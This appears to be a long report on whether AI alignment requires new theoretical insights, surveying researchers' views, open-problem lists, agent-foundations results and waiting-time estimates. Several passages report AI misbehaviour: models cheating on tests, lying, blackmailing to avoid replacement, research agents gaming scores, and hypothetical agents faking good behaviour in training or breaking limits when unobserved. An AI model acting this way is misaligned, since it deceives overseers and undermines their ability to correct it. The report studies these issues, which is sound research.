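Yudkowsky thinks a billion dollars spent on the field would produce mostly noise, because the field can't distinguish real progress from work that only looks like progress. He says researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, publish a paper and get funding. He also doubts that paying famous geniuses $5 million each to switch fields would fix this, because they usually proved their genius in areas where it quickly becomes clear who is right, and may not do as well without that feedback. Soares adds that putting more researchers on such problems doesn't speed up progress proportionally, and that some of the work has to be done one step after another.

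But Yudkowsky has more hope for large rewards that funders credibly promise in advance and pay only after someone has done good work. This works only if funders can recognise good work, so he objects mainly to paying for potential.

Christiano thinks the pessimists are judging from too little experience, because society has spent very little effort on alignment. He adds that MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, probably couldn't make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down. Yudkowsky treats this failure as a sign that such an agent is close to unworkable, while Christiano thinks it is hardly evidence at all.

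Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, goes further. Transformer quotes him as saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks political will for international coordination, together with significant investment in safety work, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. Much of that reduction could come from companies moving more slowly and carefully, which would lower the risk even if the extra researchers had no new ideas. So his estimate is stronger evidence that effort matters than that effort produces insights.

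About 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025. Nobody knows what 6,000 would have found, because the field has never been that large.

### The case for ordinary research

People can expect ordinary research to be enough without believing that alignment is easy. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be catastrophic. But he thinks Yudkowsky often moves from this to the separate claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from failures before then. Researchers can build small models that show particular failures, and they can work towards standards they can't yet meet for understanding how models work internally. They can even study deceptive behaviour in advance. Later problems matter only if they solve this one, and they can study those problems then.

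He also thinks pessimists dismiss methods too quickly. An objection to one version of a method doesn't show that every version will fail, because future researchers can choose the details. To show that a whole line of research will fail, a critic must explain why nobody will find a way around the objection after learning more.

AI systems could also contribute. Christiano expects them to suggest and criticize ideas well before they can double the speed of AI research, and to help alignment research greatly by the time they can. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check such contributions. Christiano replies that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

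Two of his concessions make his view less comforting. Engineers usually settle arguments about methods by seeing which ones fail, but companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not see a clear failure until it is too late. He also thinks no existing plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of changes. His argument is therefore much better evidence that research can solve alignment than that companies will wait for a solution.

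Leike's case depends even more on AI doing the research. In 2023, when he led alignment work at OpenAI, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the field had an approach it could improve step by step. He also argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many important tasks, including alignment research.

By January 2026 Leike could point to improvements in how models behaved. Early in 2025 several new models had worrying habits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Developers had trained these models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. He says the memo didn't age well. Anthropic's models became considerably better behaved between May and November 2025, according to automated audits in which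 one AI tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Anthropic added specially written training examples and tasks to stop its models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, and from September 2025 the rate of that behaviour was close to zero.

Leike calls these interventions simple, and they required no new theory of goals. He admits that they worked on models whose outputs people can still read. For more capable systems, he doesn't think people need to solve the problem directly. They only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Human researchers could check its work, because alignment research is what they know best. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with the same research ability can too.

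This argument does not require knowing how many insights are missing. Even if alignment needs five, Leike can leave all five to the automated researcher, provided that ordinary methods are enough to build it (own inference).

The weak point is checking the researcher's work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model means for a stronger one. Experts can agree on whether a proof is correct, but their judgement on some fuzzy tasks is systematically wrong, so an AI that learns to satisfy them learns to repeat their mistakes. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred automated studies supporting one conclusion could provide little more evidence than one.

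Leike says his team spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve AI performance on hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. He suggests getting around this by having models try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and repeat those experiments. Repetition would catch chance results, but it would be much less useful against a mistake that every copy of the model makes (own inference). Someone who counts missing insights could reasonably add "how to check fuzzy research" to the list.

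### Experiments as a source of insights

It is also possible that alignment does need new ideas and that ordinary research will find them. Ngo says that studying more advanced systems will make major insights much easier to reach, so one reasonable strategy is to continue with experiments and engineering while watching for unexpected results that might point to those insights.

Relativity is one of Ngo's best examples of an insight, and experiments helped show that physics needed one. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, and in 1905 Einstein's special relativity made the ether unnecessary.

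Wentworth has noticed that physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see places to start where other people don't. One critic replied that physicists are used to using experiments to rule out theories. Without them, as in string theory, physicists can argue for decades about whether beautiful mathematics describes anything real. The critic expected theoretical work on alignment to have the same trouble.

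If experiments supply the insights, a count of the missing ones could still be correct, but it would be harder to predict when they will arrive. The rate would depend on which systems researchers could study, so the rate before large language models would be a poor guide to the rate after them. The most useful systems to study might also be the most dangerous to build (own inference).

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

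In a late 2025 essay, Hubinger considers whether the success of recent models shows that alignment is easier than people feared. He concludes that their success doesn't test the main reasons for expecting it to be hard. At the beginning of 2024, he had put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned personas, which are characters a model learns to play, at 10 to 15 per cent. He put the chance of catastrophe from training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods at another 20 to 25 per cent.

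Researchers have found misaligned personas since then, but only ones that are easy to catch. These models stated their bad intentions in their visible reasoning, or misbehaved in made-up situations designed to tempt them. Hubinger suspects that such models are partly imitating fictional AIs. A more capable model could instead imitate what it predicts a real superintelligence would do, and if that character were misaligned, it might be much harder to catch.

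Hubinger worries most about training AI on long projects, such as running a company. An AI that does this well has a reason to gather money and influence. Enough training of this kind could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training so that developers don't change its goals. Rewarding good results would then no longer correct the goals, because the agent would already be producing good results. Hubinger thinks AI companies had barely begun this type of training.

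Leike can cite the same models as evidence that ordinary methods keep working, while Yudkowsky and Soares can say that those methods have only been tested on the easy cases. Both views fit well-behaved models in 2025, so the essay does little to decide between them, though it explains clearly why the good behaviour is weak evidence.

An August 2026 experiment comes closer to testing whether progress needs new ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery of users' opinions and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each on a small language model for about half an hour, and shared their results.

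The agents were trying to improve performance on three to five tests for each failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The researchers combined these fractions across tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so that an agent couldn't do well by fixing one test and ignoring another. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent (own arithmetic). The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

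For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further checks kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the original models in nearly all open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The participants spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the computers used for training. A person paid $150 an hour for eight hours would cost $1,200 (own arithmetic).

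The comparison is much less fair than it looks, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. With that many attempts, the best score is probably due in part to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Giving agents a human researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their performance. The range of methods they tried stayed about the same, or narrowed slightly, while their scores kept rising. For these failures, repeated testing seems to have mattered more than a wide search for new concepts. Drexler would expect this, and it is good evidence against the strong view that alignment work without a major insight produces only noise.

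But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that they could measure, which they contrast with harder tasks such as supervising systems whose work people can't judge. The agents also sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. On a problem without reliable tests, it would be harder to know what to exclude. So the study supports incremental work on known failures, but hardly tests whether the methods would still work on a system far more capable than people.

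Soares had already said in 2022 that he wouldn't count such results against his view. He expected AI systems to improve on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and thought this would give people a false sense of security. The study therefore shouldn't change his mind much, and it can't count as a success for ordinary research on the hard cases either.

A failed safety test could be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a company cancels the release of a new model because it sometimes takes unauthorized actions in internal tests. An optimist could say that the company found a fault and held the model back, as an engineering company should, while a pessimist could say that it still didn't know how to keep its newest model within set limits (own illustration).

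The cancelled release alone wouldn't favour either side. If the company could correct such a fault with ordinary training, and the correction still worked in the next, more capable model, that would be some evidence for Christiano's picture of gradual progress. If each new model needed a fresh correction, or learned to break the limits only when nobody was checking, Yudkowsky's view would look stronger (own inference).

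Even then the two sides might not agree. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's predictions begin to apply only at some later stage of AI development, which makes his record impossible to assess. Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance which levels. He admits people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, and calls this an inconvenient property of his view.

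## Lists of missing insights and what has been solved

Alignment theory has no agreed list of missing insights. Several researchers have published lists of open problems, which are the nearest thing to a count, but solving one problem may take one insight or several. It also matters whether the people who wrote a list think that solving everything on it would be enough to solve alignment.

### MIRI's lists

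Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's research agenda under six topics. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced it with a supporting paper on each:

- realistic world-models, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent
- decision theory, or how to work out what would happen if an agent did something it won't in fact do
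- logical uncertainty, or how to reason about the consequences of known facts before working them out
- Vingean reflection, or how to trust an agent more intelligent than oneself
- corrigibility, or how to build an agent that accepts correction
- value learning, or how an agent can learn what its operators want

Within these topics, Soares and Fallenstein state 14 technical problems and one philosophical problem, about how to act when unsure what is right. They argue that some theoretical insights must come before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. They claim only that solving these 15 problems would make alignment easier, not that the list is complete.

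Their criteria for choosing problems also make the total a poor count of what is missing. They wanted problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that were specific to alignment, and that people couldn't safely leave to an AI. They considered program verification (proving that software does what it should) absolutely crucial, but left it out because plenty of people already worked on it.

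Taylor and colleagues (2016) published a second MIRI agenda, with eight research areas aimed at systems built with machine learning. This raised the total number of headings from six in 2014 to 14 in 2016 (own arithmetic), but the increase did not reflect a discovery that alignment was twice as hard. The two agendas also overlap, because the second was built around specifying values and tolerating errors, which were both in the first.

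In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reorganised the first agenda around the contrast between two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is outside the video game he plays, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a full model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Theorists understand idealised agents like Alexei fairly well, but not agents like Emmy.

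Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulty into four areas and name ten open problems. Eight of the ten go back to the 2014 agenda (own count). One of the two new problems concerns agents that appear inside other agents. A system designed to build houses might search for a good way to make stairs and find a program whose only goal is to make stairs. If the program is intelligent enough, it may work against the rest of the system. The other new problem, logical updatelessness, combines two earlier lines of research, and the results described below explain its origin.

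They say that the four areas are parts of one problem and that they are not arguing that AI needs particular insights. They hope to build up background understanding until alignment becomes more manageable. So they don't claim that their ten problems are sufficient either, and someone who accepted their description could reasonably put the number at one.

### Ngo's eight candidates

In 2022, Ngo listed existing ideas rather than missing ones and asked whether any of them might be enough to solve the hard version of alignment, in which the solution must keep working as systems become far more capable.

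| Candidate | Ngo's assessment |
|---|---|
| An AI that reliably imitates people would avoid many disasters (Christiano's approach, as Yudkowsky describes it) | The line between imitation and training by reward is less clear than he once thought |
| People can supervise a complex task by splitting it into parts | People do this by default, and nobody has made much progress on how to split the tasks |
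| Deception is much harder for a network that uses the same internal connections for several purposes | His main reason for optimism about eliciting latent knowledge, with no specific objection |
| An agent that is unsure what people want will accept correction (Stuart Russell) | He rejects it for the same reasons as Yudkowsky |
| An agent can be capable without caring about the long term (Hubinger) | Long projects need long-range thinking, and nobody knows how to keep that from becoming pursuit of a goal |
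| Generating realistic training data removes the failures caused by too little data (Michael Cohen) | Nobody can efficiently separate a system's model of the world from its way of acting |
| Developers can combine systems trained on limited tasks (Drexler) | It greatly underrates general intelligence and the gains from larger single models |
| Functional decision theory | About the right size, but it doesn't address alignment directly |

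Ngo thinks each idea might help if alignment turns out to be easy. His objections vary a lot in strength. He explains why he doubts Hubinger's idea, but only refers to someone else's argument against Russell's. The people behind most of the ideas would dispute his verdicts.

Ngo also asked readers to suggest ideas he had missed. One reader proposed that a learning system tends to protect its early goals, so good behaviour might survive if developers taught it early enough. Ngo found this interesting but not a particularly strong reason for optimism.

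If he is right about all eight candidates, at least one insight is still missing. There could be one or twenty, because we can't infer the number of missing insights from the failure of eight candidates.

### Kosoy's and Wentworth's problems

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at a group called CORAL, comes closest to offering a list that would be enough. Her *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy names five problems with it:

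1. No computer could run AIXI, and real agents have tight limits on computing power.
2. AIXI does well on average across possible worlds, but an agent needs to do well in the one it is in.
3. AIXI cares only about what it observes, while people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria.
4. AIXI measures how simple a theory is from its own point of view, as if physicists preferred the simplest account of the colours on their retinas to the simplest laws for particles.
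5. There is no good general way to tell which systems are agents and what they want.

The second problem has three parts. First, some mistakes are irreversible, such as jumping off a cliff, so an agent can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. Second, a world can be simple to describe and still very slow to learn. A 20-bit password is short, but an agent that guesses without repeating itself needs about 500,000 attempts on average to find it (own arithmetic). Third, the true world may not be among the possibilities the agent considers. Counting these parts separately raises Kosoy's total from five to seven.

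In 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that this research would lead to a solution but less sure that it would arrive in time, and she thought most of the work was still ahead. She disagreed with Soares about whether adding researchers would help, because she had many problems they could work on in parallel. She has since described a route from efficient methods of predicting sequences to more realistic theories of agents. She says completing it would arguably solve inner alignment and a realistic version of the diamond problem, and would open the way to a full solution, though confirming this would take further work.

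In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) wants to understand which concepts are natural, meaning that very different minds would all find them useful. Researchers could then find human concepts inside an AI and make it pursue a suitable one. His standard example is a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their positions and speeds soon grows until detailed prediction is impossible. Only a few facts still help to predict the gas, such as its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. An alien or a superintelligence would have to rely on the same facts.

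Wentworth lists four likely next bottlenecks on the physical side: why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, how to represent the information that matters, what general rules large-scale laws follow, and how to fill in realistic small-scale detail from a summary. On the side of the mind, the one open question is how a trained network represents the structure of its surroundings. He doesn't claim that the four bottlenecks are a complete list, and says he doesn't yet know what the next breakthrough will look like.

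### A single obstacle

The 2026 post *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* objects to long lists altogether. Its author calls earlier lists "eclectic" and looks for a single underlying difficulty, partly because so many different proposals have failed.

The argument begins with the difficulty of defining what it means for a machine to serve a particular person. If the rule is to obey whoever uses a certain terminal, the machine could seize the terminal and obey itself. A network can learn what a cat is without a written definition, because a picture shows most of what it needs to recognise one. But people want very different things in different situations, so to learn what they want, a machine probably has to act, see what happens and accept corrections. It therefore needs to become competent before it has fully learned what people want, and a competent machine can interfere with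 the corrections.

One option is to let researchers read the machine's thoughts and correct it more precisely. But a misaligned machine would then have a reason to make its thoughts unreadable, and small failures could add up. Systems that only make predictions may be less likely to interfere, but they are also less useful.

The author doesn't claim to have proved that this is the only obstacle, which would require showing that it blocks every known route to alignment. The author would also have liked to express it as an equation. In a comment, another researcher replied that there were several core problems and linked to a partial list.

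### Whether the lists agree

The table compares the lists by topic, leaving out Ngo's because he collected possible answers. "Partly" means that a list includes the topic as part of another problem. The classifications are judgements made for this report.

| Topic | MIRI, 2014 | MIRI, 2019 | Kosoy, 2023 | Wentworth, 2025 | Single obstacle, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that are part of their world | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
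| What would happen if the agent acted differently | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reasoning with limited computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Connecting goals or concepts to a model of the world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Trusting a more intelligent successor | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accepting correction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Learning what people want | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
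| Unwanted agents inside a system | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| **Number of items** | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Claimed to be sufficient** | No | No | Nearly, in a later version | No | No |

The number of items falls from 15 to 1 over twelve years. The later lists have different authors and broader items, so most of the fall reflects how finely people divide the problem rather than progress towards a solution.

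The two MIRI lists agree most closely, but this is weak evidence that these are the right problems, because Demski and Garrabrant largely rearranged the earlier agenda. They say the lists overlap because both came from asking which parts of real-world decision-making seemed most confusing.

The agreement on connecting goals or concepts to a model of the world is more impressive. Kosoy reached this problem by asking what AIXI can't care about, and Wentworth by studying gases and neural networks. The 2026 author met a version of it when trying to specify one person. They all knew the earlier work, so they weren't independent, but this would still be the best candidate for a single missing piece (own inference). The only other item in all five lists is learning what people want, which depends on solving this problem.

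### Early results on decisions and games

Researchers have solved some problems in this area, and the dates roughly show how often such results arrive. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 for situations where someone can predict what an agent will do. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, he asks you for $100. On heads, he gives you $10,000 only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen the coin land tails, you seem to gain nothing by paying, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average (own arithmetic).

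Dai proposed that an agent should choose its whole policy from that earlier standpoint and stick to it. The agent should also allow for the predictor running the same calculation, as in functional decision theory. The answer took 40 years if we count from 1969, when Robert Nozick published the best-known problem with a predictor, or a few months if we count from the coin problem, which dates from 2009.

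Another result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version played by computer programs that can read each other's code. A program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but this fails if the other program's code differs even slightly.

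As Soares and Fallenstein report, Mihály Bárász and colleagues found a sturdier solution in 2014. The simplest of their programs cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which says that if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then you can prove the statement itself. Here, one can prove that if there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so they do cooperate. A program that always betrays gets no cooperation, because its opponent cannot prove that it will cooperate.

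Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to get a simple decision wrong, as Demski and Garrabrant show. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. It then takes the $5. In logic, an "if" statement is true when its condition is false, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. A proof of this absurd claim would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. An agent of this design that searches long enough always takes the $5.

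Reflective oracles address a problem about agents that model each other, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer formulated in 1993. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program uses the oracle too. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. The oracle answers such a query at random, so that both outputs are equally likely and neither answer is wrong.

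In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to describe agents that can learn about one another without circular reasoning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out as a limitation that the agents must all use the same one of many possible oracles, almost as if one designer had coordinated them.

### Logical induction

Logical induction, probably the field's best-known result, deals with uncertainty about things a reasoner could in principle work out. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball through one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the machine and still be unsure where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what they know.

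Logicians had been studying how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements since at least the 1950s. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an assignment with many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program could even approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein thought part of the difficulty was that nobody knew which properties to ask for or which were possible.

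In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues replaced the list of properties with one requirement, which they expressed as a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. Each day a theorem prover settles a few more statements, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. Every computer program that runs reasonably fast is a trader. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. By this definition, good reasoning means setting prices that no trader can exploit.

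Suppose the market prices a statement at 70 cents and its opposite at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of them is true, so the trader will owe $1 and keep 20 cents. If this kept happening, the trader's winnings would have no limit, so the prices of a statement and its opposite must eventually add up to about $1.

The requirement also covers patterns that nobody has proved. Suppose that on day *n* the market prices a share that pays $1 if digit number 10<sup>*n*</sup> of π is a 7, long before anyone can calculate that digit. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share each day. Assuming the digits behave as if they were random, the trader would pay out on about one share in ten and gain an average of 20 cents a share (own arithmetic). To avoid exploitation, the price must approach 10 cents, which matches the 10% probability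 a sensible person would give if they couldn't calculate the digit.

Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave a procedure for finding such prices. Each day it includes more traders from a list of all possible ones, and it stops any that could lose more than a fixed budget. It combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which this trader can gain practically nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist if the traders' orders change smoothly with the price. If the large trader is buying, the procedure can raise the price until the trader stops or the price reaches $1, where a buyer can't make a profit.

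Many of the properties people had wanted separately follow from this one requirement. The prices settle over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. The market often learns to give provable statements high prices before anyone has found the proofs. It also learns to price statements about its own prices accurately and to trust its future prices. This self-trust is a small step towards solving the separate problem of trusting a more intelligent successor.

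The result left a lot open. The procedure is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. It might assign a statement a badly wrong probability for an enormous time, and no one can calculate in advance when it will improve. It also covers an agent's beliefs but not its decisions, so it doesn't show how the agent should reason about actions it won't take.

Combining logical induction with updateless decision theory causes another difficulty. Suppose the predictor in the coin problem uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. An updateless agent should choose its policy from a standpoint at which the digit was still uncertain. A logical inductor has no single obvious standpoint like this, because its beliefs about mathematics change as it calculates. If it uses beliefs from too early in its calculations, they will be unreliable about everything else too. Demski and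 Garrabrant call this problem logical updatelessness, and it became one of the two new items on their list.

### Results since 2020

Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose true environment is not among the possibilities they can consider. Each hypothesis may describe only part of the world, without giving exact probabilities for everything. For example, an agent might know that every second signal is a zero but have no idea about the others. The agent then chooses the action that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, this approach leads naturally to a form of updateless decision theory.

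Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as a way to work out from data which of two things came first. The usual methods, which Judea Pearl and others developed, start from a given set of variables. Garrabrant also considers new variables made by combining them. Suppose a sender transmits ones 80 per cent of the time, and noise flips one signal in ten. Someone who sees the sent and received signals as two unlabelled columns of data wants to know which column was sent.

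They can add a third column showing whether the first two differ. Ten per cent of signals are wrong, whether they were sent as a one or a zero. Among signals received as a one, about 3 per cent are wrong, compared with 31 per cent of those received as a zero (own arithmetic). The errors are unrelated to the sent column but related to the received column, so the sent column must come first. Garrabrant's theory generalises this reasoning into a definition of time order.

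Wentworth and David Lorell developed natural latents, their main tool for finding natural concepts, around the end of 2023. A natural latent is a fact about a system that explains how its parts are related and that observers can work out from different parts separately. If you toss a bent coin 2,000 times, the first thousand tosses help you predict the second thousand only by helping you estimate the coin's bias. Either thousand is also enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points. So the bias is very nearly a natural latent, and two people who study different halves should arrive at the same concept.

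The theory has been harder to put into practice. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on it. The editor didn't work very well, and they later considered the project a major mistake. One reader of Wentworth's 2025 plan doubted that natural latents were much progress, but admitted to not having followed the recent work in detail. The reader also argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind.

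Research on these subjects continues on a small scale. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on Wentworth's topic and lists newer results such as a follow-up to finite factored sets.

### How often results arrive

The table shows how long each result took. The dates when someone clearly stated each problem are judgements made for this report, and two problems have both an early and a late date.

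| Result | Year | Problem stated | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless decision theory | 2009 | 1969 or 2009 | 40 or less than 1 |
| Cooperation through proofs | 2014 | 2004 | 10 |
| Reflective oracles | 2016 | 1993 | 23 |
| Logical induction | 2016 | 1964 or 2014 | 52 or 2 |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | 2018 | 2 |
| Finite factored sets | 2021 | 1991 | 30 |
| Natural latents | 2023 | 2021 | 2 |

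The median result took 23 years with the early dates and two years with the late dates. Changing only two entries makes this difference because the field often restated an old problem in its own terms shortly before solving it. Both medians leave out unsolved problems, such as the 2014 question about how to build an agent that accepts correction.

The arrival rate is a little easier to estimate. Seven results in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 is about 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. If results arrive at random around a steady average, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one every 14 months to one every six years (own arithmetic). The true rate is probably somewhat lower than 0.4 a year, because the period starts with the first result and leaves out the wait before it.

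The choice of which results to count adds more uncertainty to the rate than chance does. Counting only updateless decision theory and logical induction would give one result every eight or nine years, while counting every new theorem would give several a year. Kosoy alone announced infra-Bayesian results in May 2024 and April 2025, and the *Conference Program* of a 2026 learning-theory meeting includes another of her papers. None of these rates measures how quickly alignment is getting closer, because nobody has shown that alignment needs any of these results.

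### Whether fewer insights are now missing

Logical induction is the clearest test, because Soares and Fallenstein had written down the problem beforehand. They asked how a limited reasoner could approximate consistent probabilities for logical statements, and which starting probabilities it should use. Logical induction gave a good answer to both questions with one result, so a strict reader could reduce their 14 technical problems to 12.

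By 2019, however, all six original topics were still on MIRI's list, and Demski and Garrabrant had added two problems. One was logical updatelessness, the problem of combining updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty. It grew partly out of earlier results, since nobody could pose it before both subjects existed in some form. The other, unwanted agents inside a system, came more from thinking about what a powerful search might find. On this reading, solving two problems exposed one new problem, or an average of 0.5 new problems per solved one (own inference).

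The total number of problems to solve depends heavily on that ratio. If each solved problem exposes half a new one on average, a list of three means six problems in total, because the first three expose one and a half more, those expose three quarters of another, and so on. If each exposes one new problem on average, the list never gets shorter (own arithmetic). Two solved problems are far too few to tell which case is closer to the truth.

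A longer list can also be a sign of progress. Before natural latents, Wentworth could ask what makes a concept natural. Now he can ask the more specific questions of how to represent the information that natural latents identify and what laws it follows. Whether these count as new problems or parts of the old one depends on how finely the person counting divides them.

One idea can also remove several items from a list at once. *Four of Mitchell's open problems are closed* (2025) reviews nine open problems in machine learning that Tom Mitchell listed in 2006, and argues that four now have practical solutions. One approach largely solved two of them: whether unlabelled data could help a system learn a labelled task, and how learning one task could help with another. The article cites some of the same work for both, including language models from 2018 and 2019 that learned from large amounts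 of ordinary text before developers adapted them to particular tasks.

It was easier to tell which problems machine learning had solved, because people could see that the systems worked. The article counts a problem as solved when the field has gone from having no working system to having practical ones. Agent foundations has no comparable test for most of its problems, so even a well-known result may not settle whether a problem is solved. For example, Garrabrant led the work on logical induction in 2016, but in 2019 he and Demski still listed logical uncertainty among the major open problems.

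## From a number of insights to a number of years

Suppose a funder accepts that alignment needs four more insights and wants to know the chance that researchers will find them all within 20 years. She needs to know how often such insights arrive and whether researchers can look for all four at once. Nobody can reliably answer either question, but an example with invented figures shows how much each matters.

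### Waiting for one insight

Say that an insight takes 25 years to arrive on average, so the field has about a 4 per cent chance of finding it in any given year. If that chance never changes, the field fails 20 years in a row with probability 0.96<sup>20</sup>, or about 44 per cent. Replacing the years with ever shorter periods gives the exact formula, called the exponential distribution:

chance of finding the insight within *t* years = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

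Here *m* is the average wait and e is about 2.718. With *m* = 25 and *t* = 20, the chance is 55 per cent (own arithmetic).

Half of such insights arrive within about 17 years, well before the average, because a few very long waits pull the average up. Under the formula, time already spent searching also doesn't shorten the expected wait, so a field that has searched for 20 years without success still has an average of 25 years to go. This is true of a radioactive atom's decay and roughly true of a shop waiting for a piano buyer, but research is different. Researchers who have ruled out ten bad approaches may be closer to a good one, or they may have learned that the problem is harder than they thought.

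### Waiting for four

Sometimes researchers can't start on one insight until they have another, as with logical updatelessness. If all four insights have to come in order and each takes 25 years on average, the average total wait is 4 × 25 = 100 years. The Erlang distribution gives the chance of finishing by a given date.

The easiest way to calculate it is to add up the ways of failing. At one insight every 25 years, a 20-year period produces an average of 0.8 insights. The chance of finding none is 44.9 per cent, of finding exactly one 35.9 per cent, exactly two 14.4 per cent and exactly three 3.8 per cent. Together these come to 99.1 per cent, so the chance of finding all four is 0.9 per cent. In general, for *k* insights:

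chance of finding all *k* within *t* years = 1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup>(1 + *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + *x*<sup>*k*−1</sup>/(*k*−1)!), where *x* = *t*/*m*

If researchers can look for all four insights at once, and finding one doesn't help with the others, the field has to wait only for the slowest. Each insight has a 55 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, so the chance that all four do is 0.55<sup>4</sup>, or about 9 per cent. The average wait for the slowest is 52 years (own arithmetic), about half the wait if the four had to be found in order and about twice the wait for one.

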